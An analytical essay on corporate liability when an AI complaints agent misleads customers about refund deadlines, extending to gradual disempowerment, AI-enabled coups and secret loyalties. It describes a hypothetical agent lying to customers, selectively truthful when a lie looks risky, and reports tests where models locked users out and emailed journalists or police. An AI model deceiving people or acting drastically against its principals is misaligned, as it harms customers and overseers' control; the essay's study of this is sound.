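English courts have traditionally applied the directing-mind rule, under which a company knows and intends what its board and a few very senior officers know and intend. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price after the reduced-price packets had run out. The House of Lords held that the shop's manager, who should have checked, was too junior to count as the company, so Tesco escaped conviction.

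The wholesaler's owner is certainly its directing mind, but she knew nothing about the two-day answers, so under this rule the firm didn't know either. Critics have long complained that the rule works best for small firms, where the boss knows what is going on, and worst for large ones, where knowledge is scattered among people below the board. An AI agent can create the same problem in a firm of four people, because the boss may not know what the agent is doing.

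Employer liability also covers the acts of much more junior staff. An employer is usually liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, and American federal courts have applied this rule to crimes as well since a Supreme Court decision of 1909. If a human complaints clerk had lied to the cafés to meet his target, the wholesaler would be liable for his deceit. If an AI agent in the same job told the same lie, there might be no wrongdoer. O'Keefe (2025) explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law places duties on persons and AI agents are not persons, so it is unclear how one could break the law.

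The agent's answers can still be the wholesaler's own statements. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, adopts two Australian judges' distinction between answering for someone else's wrong and acting through someone else. A company that acts through another is directly responsible for its own act. Bant extends this to automated tools, which needn't be capable of responsibility themselves. On this view, the wholesaler made the false statement, but a claimant would still have to show that the wholesaler knew it was false.

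The Privy Council took a more flexible approach in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995). Two investment managers had bought a large stake in a New Zealand company for Meridian without giving the notice the law required, and the board didn't know. Lord Hoffmann asked whose knowledge should count, given the purpose of the rule. This rule was meant to tell the market promptly who was buying shares, and companies could have defeated that purpose by keeping their boards ignorant if only the board's knowledge had counted. The knowledge of whoever had authority to buy the shares therefore counted as Meridian's.

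Similarly, a rule against lying to customers about refunds would do little if only the owner's knowledge counted. The natural choice would be to count the knowledge of whoever handles complaints, but at the wholesaler the AI agent handles them. A court could say that the agent's information counts as the firm's, since the rule's purpose is the same whether a person or an AI does the job. But that would extend *Meridian*, which was about choosing among people, all of whom had minds.

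Under another rule, courts add together what different employees know. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly used several cheques at once to withdraw more than $10,000 in cash, and the bank didn't file the reports the law required. A federal appeals court accepted that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge, because a company shouldn't escape a duty by dividing up the work.

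At the wholesaler, the sales manager knows that customers have 14 days, and the finance manager knows that refunds have fallen. Together these facts might make somebody suspicious, but they don't reveal the agent's false answer. If the operations manager had seen some of the agent's messages without knowing the terms of sale, the three managers' combined knowledge would show that the answer was false. Even then, pooling what they know would make a stronger case that the company had knowledge than that it was dishonest, because combining three people who each see nothing wrong doesn't produce dishonesty.

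### Reading intention from a system

Bant proposes a model she calls "systems intentionality", which involves looking at how the company works instead of searching for a guilty person. A company has no natural mind, so it has to think and act through its systems, policies and practices. In her view, these embody the company's intention as well as providing evidence of it, whereas a person's behaviour only provides evidence.

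Her usual illustration is a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe evidently means to bake a cake, whether she beats the eggs herself or uses a food processor. If the cook says she is baking cakes but produces pancakes once or twice, it could be a mistake. If she keeps using the same steps and starts selling the pancakes, she is following a pancake recipe, even if it is labelled a cake recipe.

Applied to companies, the model works as follows:

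- A company that operates a system intends to act in that way, because a system coordinates conduct for some purpose.
- If the system is apt to produce a particular result, and always or usually does so, a court may find that the company intended that result too.
- A company knows the main features that its system needs in order to work.
- A company that claims its system made a mistake has to prove it, for example by showing that a step failed.

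Bant would also call a company reckless if its system creates an obvious risk of harm and it unreasonably keeps using the system with no way to detect or correct that harm. She applies this to the Australian financial firm AMP, whose automated systems kept charging some customers for life insurance and financial advice after they had died. AMP must have known that its customers would die, yet it had no adequate way to stop the charges. It also kept running the systems after it learned of the problem, so Bant finds the conclusion that it intended to take the money irresistible.

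The wholesaler's case is less clear. It intended to have an AI agent answer complaints, and it must have known that an agent with a target for cutting refunds might discourage claims. In the first week, the two-day answer looks like a mistake. After six months and 300 customers, with nobody at the firm reading the answers, a court could reasonably find the firm reckless. Whether it intended to mislead customers depends partly on what share of those who asked were told two days. If it was 300 out of 320, the system regularly produced that answer, whereas 300 out of 10,000 would look much more like a fault.

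| Rule | Whose state of mind counts | Result when no employee knows | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing mind | The board and most senior officers | No knowledge or intent | The owner reads the answers and lets them continue |
| Employer liability | The employee who does wrong | No guilty employee | A human clerk tells the same lie |
| *Meridian* | Whoever the purpose of the rule points to | Uncertain, because the agent holds the post | A manager in charge of complaints finds out, or a court counts the agent's information |
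| Pooled knowledge | All employees together | Not enough knowledge | One employee sees the answers and another knows the terms |
| Systems intentionality | The company, through its systems in practice | Probably recklessness, possibly intent | The firm proves a fault and corrects it promptly |

Bant's model is the only one of the five that clearly doesn't require any person to have known. But it was easier to apply to AMP's fees than it would be to an AI agent. Bant says a system of conduct isn't an autonomous agent, because code has no autonomy in making decisions. A court can therefore learn the company's choices from the program's settings. The wholesaler's settings would show a target for refunds and perhaps an instruction to follow the terms of sale. They wouldn't show the two-day deadline, because the agent came up with it.

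The result also depends on how broadly a court describes the system. The court could describe it as "answer complaints according to our terms", in which case it failed and the firm has a good argument that it made a mistake, or as "answer complaints as cheaply as possible and don't check", in which case it worked. Bant prefers a broad view that covers what the company did over time, including how it responded to harm. This is sensible when customers have been complaining for months, but harsher on a firm that has had no complaints because its customers believed what they were told.

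One might object that the model treats carelessness as knowledge. We don't normally say that a woman knows what is in a letter because she should have opened it. Bant could answer that a woman can know things she has never written down, whereas a company has only its systems. That justifies examining the systems, but not assuming that they contain the missing knowledge. The wholesaler seems better described as reckless, unless there is evidence that something in the firm used the correct deadline.

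### A college that removed its safeguards

Judges have begun to use Bant's approach. In *Productivity Partners v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia considered an online college that paid recruiters by commission. Under a government loan scheme, the college collected fees for each student who was still enrolled on a certain date, and the student then owed the government the fees plus 20%. Some recruiters signed up people who were unsuitable or didn't realize they had enrolled.

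The college had two safeguards against this. One was to withdraw students who never engaged with the course online and couldn't be reached. The safeguards had been effective, and about half of the students withdrew before the college could claim their fees. In September 2015, with its market share falling, the college removed both safeguards. Its earnings and those of the recruiters then rose sharply.

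All seven judges held that the college's conduct was unconscionable, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*. In Australian consumer law, this means roughly that the conduct fell so far short of accepted commercial standards that it offended conscience. The college had argued that it never intended the risks to come about. Justice Edelman accepted that it might not have wanted misconduct for its own sake, but held that it had chosen misconduct or unsuitable enrolments as a means to profit. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Both judges drew on Bant's work, and Edelman expressly stated that a company's system can include automated processes.

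This is important support for the model, but it isn't yet a general rule. Gordon and Edelman wrote separately, and Bant says only that two other judges arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis. barnoldlaw's *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024) reproduces the reasons of Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot, who relied on the trial judge's detailed findings about what the college knew and why it changed its process. The trial judge said that if the college had been trying to protect people and misjudged how, "the situation would have been quite different".

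Some people also knew the essential facts. One of them, Blake Wills, a senior executive at the parent company who became the college's acting chief executive, was personally liable as an accessory. The court held that he had to know those facts but not that they amounted to unconscionable conduct. The wholesaler's owner probably wouldn't be liable as an accessory, because she didn't know the essential facts and carelessness isn't enough. If she had deliberately not looked at the agent's records so that she wouldn't find out, a court could treat that as knowledge. The case therefore gives much stronger support for finding an intention in a system that people knowingly redesigned than for finding one that nobody had noticed.

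### What courts have said about machines

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable without having to find that it knew its chatbot was wrong. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal took to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

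A café could use the same reasoning against the wholesaler, though decisions of such a tribunal don't bind other courts. According to the law firm Sprintlaw, a 2025 Australian case against the health insurer Bupa shows that the outcome of an automated claim can itself be a statement about what the customer is entitled to. On that view, the wholesaler's agent could mislead a café by rejecting a valid claim on the fifth day, even if it never mentioned a deadline.

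A claimant who has to prove knowledge can fare much worse. In *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed his defamation claim, partly because he hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, knew the statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true. OpenAI had also warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes, whereas the wholesaler gave its customers no such warning and had the correct deadline in its own terms of sale.

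The best-known ruling on what a program's owner knows is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off the usual price data. B2C2, a trading firm, had written its program to quote ten bitcoin for one ether if that happened, and the program sold ether to other customers at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it.

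No person at B2C2 knew about the trades when the programs made them. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer had known, from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were made. He had set the price as a precaution and hadn't expected anyone to accept it by mistake, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader seeing those prices would have thought, and such a trader would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong.

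The majority stressed that the programs were deterministic, meaning they always responded to the same input in the same way. Asking what the programmer had in mind makes sense when he chose every response in advance. But the complaints agent's developers had never seen the wholesaler's terms, and the owner who set its target hadn't thought about deadlines. Looking for the programmer's knowledge would lead to people who didn't know, as it did under the directing-mind rule. Lord Mance's question works better here, because any reasonable person who read the terms alongside the agent's answers would have seen that the answers were false. However, this would establish only what the firm should have realized, which isn't enough for deceit.

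### Changes to the law

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defenses, such as disputing causation or foreseeability. If the wholesaler were in California, it couldn't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own, but the cafés would still have to prove whatever knowledge their claim required.

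Britain has made it easier to convict companies by attributing more people's crimes to them, but this still requires a guilty person. Since December 2023, under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of fraud and certain other economic crimes if one of its senior managers commits the offence while acting within the scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it, which includes many people below the board. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, was drafted to extend the rule to all offences.

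The 2023 Act also created an offence of failing to prevent fraud, which came into force in September 2025. A large organization commits it if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. The wholesaler is much too small to be covered. Even at a large company, a person would have to have committed the fraud. Neither reform therefore covers a firm whose AI agent misled customers while every manager was honestly unaware of it.

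### An employee, a risk or a separate company

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would fill this gap by treating some algorithms as employees. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), he argues that a company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls and benefits from it. If the algorithm causes harm, the company should be liable as if a human employee had caused it. The complaints agent qualifies easily, since the wholesaler sets its instructions, can switch it off and saves money on refunds.

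This would prevent a firm from reducing its liability by automating a job. But an employer is liable for deceit only if an employee knew the truth or didn't care about it, so a court would still have to decide what the agent knew. An earlier article by Diamantis, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), suggests that a company's algorithms can be part of its mind, much as Otto's notebook is part of his. A court could then count the 14-day deadline in the agent's files as something the firm knew. That would be reasonable if the agent used the file, but most of a company's many files don't affect what it does.

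In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI systems don't have intentions as people do, and that a law which depends on intention could excuse the harm these systems cause. As far as possible, they would judge the people and companies who use AI systems by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care, rather than by their intentions. In their view, a company shouldn't get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

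This would work well for the café's lost £90. It is less satisfactory as a complete replacement for intent. Suppose a second wholesaler deliberately instructs its agent to say two days, and its customers lose exactly as much. An objective standard would find both firms at fault, but only one of them set out to cheat its customers, and a court would surely want to punish it more severely. So intent would come back when the court set the penalty, as it does in Australia. (When the instruction is vague rather than explicit, finding the intention is harder, as with the people who set a dial to "maximize profit".)

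In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib address the earlier step of identifying the AI system that caused the harm. If a swarm of agents defrauds someone online, the victim may not know which agent did it or who was behind it. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), they compare this to a problem with large collective enterprises, which the corporation solved by giving victims a registered entity with assets that they could sue. They propose an "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation, which people would own and AI systems would run. Argentina's government sent a bill for similar "Automated Companies" to its Congress in May 2026.

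The wholesaler's customers don't need an A-corp to know whom to sue. An A-corp would be more useful to customers who had bought flour from an anonymous online agent that then disappeared. The form could also make things worse for the wholesaler's customers if the firm moved its complaints agent into an A-corp with £500 in the bank, then tried to argue that the A-corp had made the false statements. A law that allowed A-corps would therefore need rules on how much money they must hold and when their owners also have to pay. It would also need a rule for deciding what an A-corp knows, because an A-corp would have no human managers whose knowledge could be attributed to it under the directing-mind rule.

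An article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Roman *universitas*, the corporation and the Hindu idol have all had legal personality, but each acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp run by AI systems would have no such officeholders. The argument seems right about punishment in particular, because a court can take an A-corp's money or close it down but can't put a manager in the witness box and ask why customers heard "two days".

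### Does the law discover the intention or assign it?

When lawyers refer to a company's state of mind, they may mean it as a fact about the company. Bant takes a realist view, in which companies are more than the sum of their people and can themselves be responsible. According to *Institutional Theory for Corporate Law*, the modern version of "real entity" theory similarly holds that company law exists to support organizations that act autonomously. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead treats legal intent as a practical tool, which courts infer or impute to decide who is responsible rather than to describe anyone's inner life.

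Much of what courts do is plainly to assign companies a state of mind. The change in British law in December 2023 made companies guilty of frauds for which they would have escaped conviction the day before, although what they knew had not changed. *Meridian* does this openly, choosing whose knowledge counts according to the purpose of the rule. Edelman likewise wrote that the law "treats" a company as having an intention. Under Bant's approach, a company must prove that its system made a mistake. Some companies whose systems did make one will fail to prove it, and the law will then assign them an intention they never had.

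But courts can't assign a company whatever intention they like. The college in *Productivity Partners* removed the safeguards because they were reducing its enrolments. If enrolments hadn't recovered, it would probably have looked for another way to raise them, so by planning theory's test it intended to raise them. List and Pettit's conditions for group agency would support the same conclusion, so the judges seem to have discovered, rather than assigned, at least part of the intention they described.

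The wholesaler's records would help separate the two. Suppose the agent gave the two-day answer to everyone because it had confused the refund deadline with the deadline for reporting missing items. The firm aimed to cut refunds, and the agent pursued that aim, but nothing in the firm used the correct deadline. If a court found that the wholesaler knew its answers were false, it would be assigning the firm that knowledge, perhaps to encourage other firms to check.

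Suppose instead that the agent told the truth to the 12 customers who mentioned a solicitor and said "two days" to everyone else. The correct deadline would then have guided what the firm did, because the agent used it whenever a lie looked risky. None of the four people would have known, but it would be hard to explain the firm's behaviour without saying that the firm knew.

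## What is lost when an organization no longer needs its people's cooperation?

Suppose the wholesaler's owner had wanted to cheat customers over refunds when three clerks still answered complaints. She would have had to ask the clerks to lie. One might have refused, and another might have agreed but kept paying valid claims. The third might have resigned and told a café owner why. Once an AI agent has the job, she only has to change its instructions, and nobody else at the firm needs to know.

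The clerks had some power over their boss because she needed their cooperation. They could also judge her orders by standards they had learned outside the firm, from their families or earlier jobs. This power mostly works without an argument, since a boss who expects her staff to object will often drop an idea before mentioning it.

Staff sometimes openly use their power to withhold cooperation. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract. It would have had trouble replacing the engineers who objected. Cleaners with the same objection would probably have had less effect, because this power depends on how hard people are to replace and has little to do with whether they are right.

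### Two arguments from dependence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the point to whole economies, cultures and states. They use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence that needs no sudden takeover by AI. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Organizations and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and support.
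2. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at more and more tasks, and competition pushes organizations to use them.
3. Organizations that do so depend less on people, who then have less to bargain with.
4. Formal controls, such as voting and consumer choice, grow weaker too, so they don't make up for the loss.
5. Organizations may therefore gradually stop serving people, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

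*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a formal version of the third step, for a future in which people trade with a powerful AI. Self-interest is enough to make the AI leave people what they need only while

dependence on people + cost of conflict > share that people need

Once an AI no longer depends on people, it gains nothing from trading with them. People are then safe only if the AI cares about them or would lose too much in a conflict with them.

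A similar sum works for an owner and her staff. Suppose the wholesaler could make £50,000 by selling a batch of doubtful flour, but could expect to pay £20,000 in fines and claims. If its twelve people would walk out over the sale, costing it another £60,000 in lost trade, it would lose money by selling. With AI agents in most of the posts, a walkout might cost only £5,000. The expected costs would then total £25,000, and the owner's conscience would be the main thing protecting the customers. A court could also deter the sale, but only if the expected fines and claims rose above £45,000.

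*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the same dependence but warns of a different result. People who seize or keep power illegally have always needed soldiers and officials to go along with them. If AI systems could replace them, and a head of state or the head of an AI company could make the systems loyal to himself, he would need far fewer people's consent. The paper also warns of secret loyalties, which somebody builds into AI systems without the knowledge of the institutions that use them.

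### A few people in control, or nobody

In both arguments, most people lose influence. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a few leaders gain it. Under gradual disempowerment, perhaps no person has it, and even owners and ministers might be unable to change their organizations' direction. This would be a form of what Arendt called rule by nobody, but without the human officials who ran the bureaucracies she described.

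A firm with an owner at the top and AI agents in the posts below could look the same from outside in either case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests judging people's real influence by whether they can in practice shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI works. The paper concerns civilization as a whole and leaves open how influence is spread among people, but one can also ask whether each person in a firm can do these three things.

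Suppose the wholesaler's owner tells the AI agents to accept a margin of 10% instead of 12% so that the firm can keep the small cafés as customers. Their response would test whether she can shape the firm's objectives. An instruction that costs the firm money is a better test than one the agents would have followed anyway. She can shape the objectives if prices fall and stay down, but not if the agents raise delivery charges by the same amount. She would also need figures from a source other than the agents, in case their sales report persuaded her to abandon the lower margin for no good reason.

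The next question is whether anybody else could have changed or stopped her order. Control is still shared if the finance manager could have made her reconsider, but it is concentrated in her if the agents would do whatever she said despite the managers' objections. If prices regularly match what somebody outside the firm wants, such as the company that sold the software, there may be a secret loyalty. She could also run the purchasing for a week without the agent. If nobody left at the firm can buy flour, her power to switch the agent off is of little use.

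One outcome can also turn into the other. An owner who at first gives every order herself may come to rely on what her agents tell her, just as monarchs who left government to their ministers often became figureheads. So a firm that passed these tests last year would need to repeat them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and his co-authors, guesses, without data, that their scenario is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Their scenario does seem the least likely of the three for a firm like the wholesaler, whose sole owner has strong reason to keep her agents obedient. This is less clear for a company with a million small shareholders, none of whom has much reason to check what the agents do.

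The wholesaler's customers can leave, so neither outcome would be a disaster there, but either could be disastrous in an army, a police force or a benefits agency.

### How good a check were the staff?

People often obey harmful orders. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, 26 of 40 men followed an experimenter's instructions until they had given a stranger what they believed were the strongest shocks the machine could deliver. Ordinary Wells Fargo employees opened false accounts, and Australian officials kept Robodebt going for years. In the die game run by Köbis and colleagues, only about half of the human agents refused orders to cheat fully.

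The values that staff bring to work may also be bad. In *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues summarize an article by Nneka Logan, who describes how American companies oppressed generations of African Americans through race-based employment policies and a managerial identity founded on white supremacy. The managers who carried out those policies did not act as a check on their companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more generally that people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a serious mistake.

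These cases show that staff are an unreliable check, but an organization has many staff, and one person's refusal or report may be enough. If each of twelve people independently has a one in ten chance of refusing an order or reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 72%. Real colleagues influence one another, so the check will be weaker than this where staff are frightened and may be stronger where somebody speaks up early.

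### What else restrains a firm?

Owners, customers, competitors and courts would still restrain a firm with no staff. Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that their A-corps, companies run by AI systems, would speed up gradual disempowerment. They answer that the remedies are political, because people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. They also suggest that governments could tax these companies and direct the money to people who lose their jobs to automation.

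This is a strong reply for a single firm in a working democracy. If the wholesaler sells bad flour, an inspector can close it whether or not it has any staff. The reply is weaker for the government that employs the inspector. Kulveit and colleagues think that governments, too, listen to people partly because they need them, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people could keep their formal authority after losing their effective influence.

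The outside checks also rely on insiders more than they seem to. Courts often learn about wrongdoing from an employee who kept a copy of an email. An AI agent's logs could be better evidence than anyone's memory, but somebody has to have a reason to ask for them. David Ciepley, whose article Mansell and colleagues also summarize, argues that fines on a company or its people are often ineffective and can be unjust, and that regulation will never be enough by itself. He would instead change who controls companies. He favours Danish-style industrial foundations, which plan for the long term and give part of their dividends to charity. Such a foundation could own a firm staffed by AI, although its trustees would need to pass the same tests as the wholesaler's owner.

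Competitors are the least dependable restraint. A rival may win over the customers a firm has cheated, but if the rival saves money by cheating in the same way, competition spreads the practice.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the account of gradual disempowerment leaves out resistance. He says Kulveit and his co-authors include feedback that worsens the risks but ignore feedback that would slow them down, so they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe with little opposition. He expects people to form movements and counter-movements, and to respond to what they think AI will do as well as what it has done. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Staff who expect AI agents to replace them in three years could likewise strike now, while a strike can still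 hurt their employer.

Jedlička is right that people seldom give up power quietly, which makes a smooth decline less likely. But resistance depends on people having something to withhold at the same time. The wholesaler replaced its staff one group at a time, so by the time the complaints staff had reason to strike, the buyers were already gone. A strike can also lead an owner to automate sooner.

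### Withholding recognition instead of work

A firm without staff still needs other people to recognize it. It can't own a warehouse or enforce a contract unless the law treats it as able to. Tim Mulgan's work on corporate agency suggests a way to use this dependence.

In *Corporate agency and possible futures*, Mulgan (2018) asks which account of corporate agency we should leave to future people who may face companies and other groups with no regard for human beings. He considers a "broken" future, damaged by climate change and scarcity, and a digital one in which digital beings have replaced flesh-and-blood people. Many of today's moral assumptions wouldn't hold in either future, and we can't rule either out, so he wants an account that would still be useful in both.

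His answer is "moralised extreme collectivism", the view that a corporate group is a full moral person if and only if it is reliably disposed to respond appropriately to moral reasons. According to Mansell and colleagues, he would deny that other groups are agents at all, and he mentions business corporations' disproportionate part in climate change as an example of moral unreliability. The number of people in a group wouldn't matter, so a wholesaler run by AI agents could qualify if it reliably told customers the truth about refunds.

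This gives companies a reason to behave well that doesn't depend on their staff. But denying that ruthless companies are agents is an odd way to deal with them. By List and Pettit's conditions, a firm that pursues profit consistently and cleverly is an agent, however little it cares about anyone. We would also find it harder to blame a company that isn't an agent, so the worst companies might escape blame. In an ordinary company we could blame the people instead, but a firm staffed only by AI has no people to blame.

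Full personhood may be too large a reward as well. Jon Garthoff, in another article that Mansell and colleagues describe, argues that companies can have moral obligations because they can deliberate and act, but lack moral standing because they feel nothing. He concludes that they are not suited to hold constitutional rights. It would be simpler to let companies trade only if they behave reliably, and to keep treating every company that meets List and Pettit's conditions as an agent we can blame. Somebody would still have to judge which companies were reliable, and a clever company might behave well only until it got its licence.

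### Agents that refuse

AI agents that refused harmful orders could take over the staff's role as a check on the organization. The models that Köbis and colleagues tested mostly obeyed orders to cheat, but the stakes were small, and developers train models mainly to refuse more harmful requests.

Some models have gone beyond refusing and acted against their users. In tests described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, the model was shown serious wrongdoing by its users, given the tools to act and told to take initiative. It often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of a system or emailing journalists and the police. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested models from several developers on staged cases of misconduct and found that how often they reported it to outsiders varied widely between model families. Models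 reported misconduct more often when told to act morally, and less often when given a harder task or a detailed workflow.

The effect of the workflow weakens the hope that AI staff will keep firms honest, because a well-run business would give its agents a detailed workflow anyway. The tests used invented cases and older models, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would report a real employer.

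It's also not obvious that agents should report wrongdoing more often. HurumoAI's agents made things up and stored them as facts, and an agent that did this could accuse an innocent firm. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic gives the order. But for now Anthropic wants Claude to basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, partly because it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet.

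Refusing without telling anyone is a reasonable policy for a model that can misread a ledger, but it replaces only part of what the clerks did. The clerk who resigned would have warned a café. If the agent refuses to lie about refunds and tells nobody, the owner can write the answers herself or buy a more obedient agent.

Copies of a model are also likely to agree with one another. If twelve people each had an independent one in ten chance of refusing a certain order, the chance that at least one would refuse would be 72%. If twelve agents run on a model with the same one in ten chance, and they all see the same order and respond alike, the chance stays close to 10%. This similarity is an advantage if the developer has trained the model well, because a model that refuses such orders 95% of the time is a better check than the staff of most offices.

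### Who decides what the agents refuse?

At present, the companies that develop the models largely decide which orders the models refuse, because they do the training. A developer's decision about what counts as a harmful order could apply in thousands of firms at once, whereas each clerk's conscience affected only one. This could protect many customers, but would also give the developer a say in how all those firms behave. If its leaders wanted to misuse that power, they could remove a refusal from the next version of the model. Telling a model to refuse harmful orders even from Anthropic helps only as long as Anthropic keeps training its models to do so.

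The owner has a say too, since she chooses which model to buy. If refusals cost firms money, some developers will sell models that refuse less. Employers could always look for staff with fewer scruples, but replacing twelve people takes months and leaves twelve former employees who know why they were replaced.

Legislators could require every agent to refuse certain orders, such as an order to deceive customers about their legal rights. This would stop owners from shopping around for an agent that would obey, at least among law-abiding suppliers. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig explored how law could regulate computer code, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that relying on law in this way becomes circular if AI agents help write the laws that are supposed to steer them. The law and the agents would shape each other, and people could gradually lose influence over both.

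*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that once people can't enforce such laws themselves, the enforcer must be another AI or a constraint inside the AI that the law is meant to bind. Either way, somebody has to make sure the enforcer cares about people. The wholesaler is far from that point, because an inspector can still visit it and test what its complaints agent tells customers. But if the inspectorate replaced its inspectors with AI agents, its minister could call off an inspection without persuading anyone.
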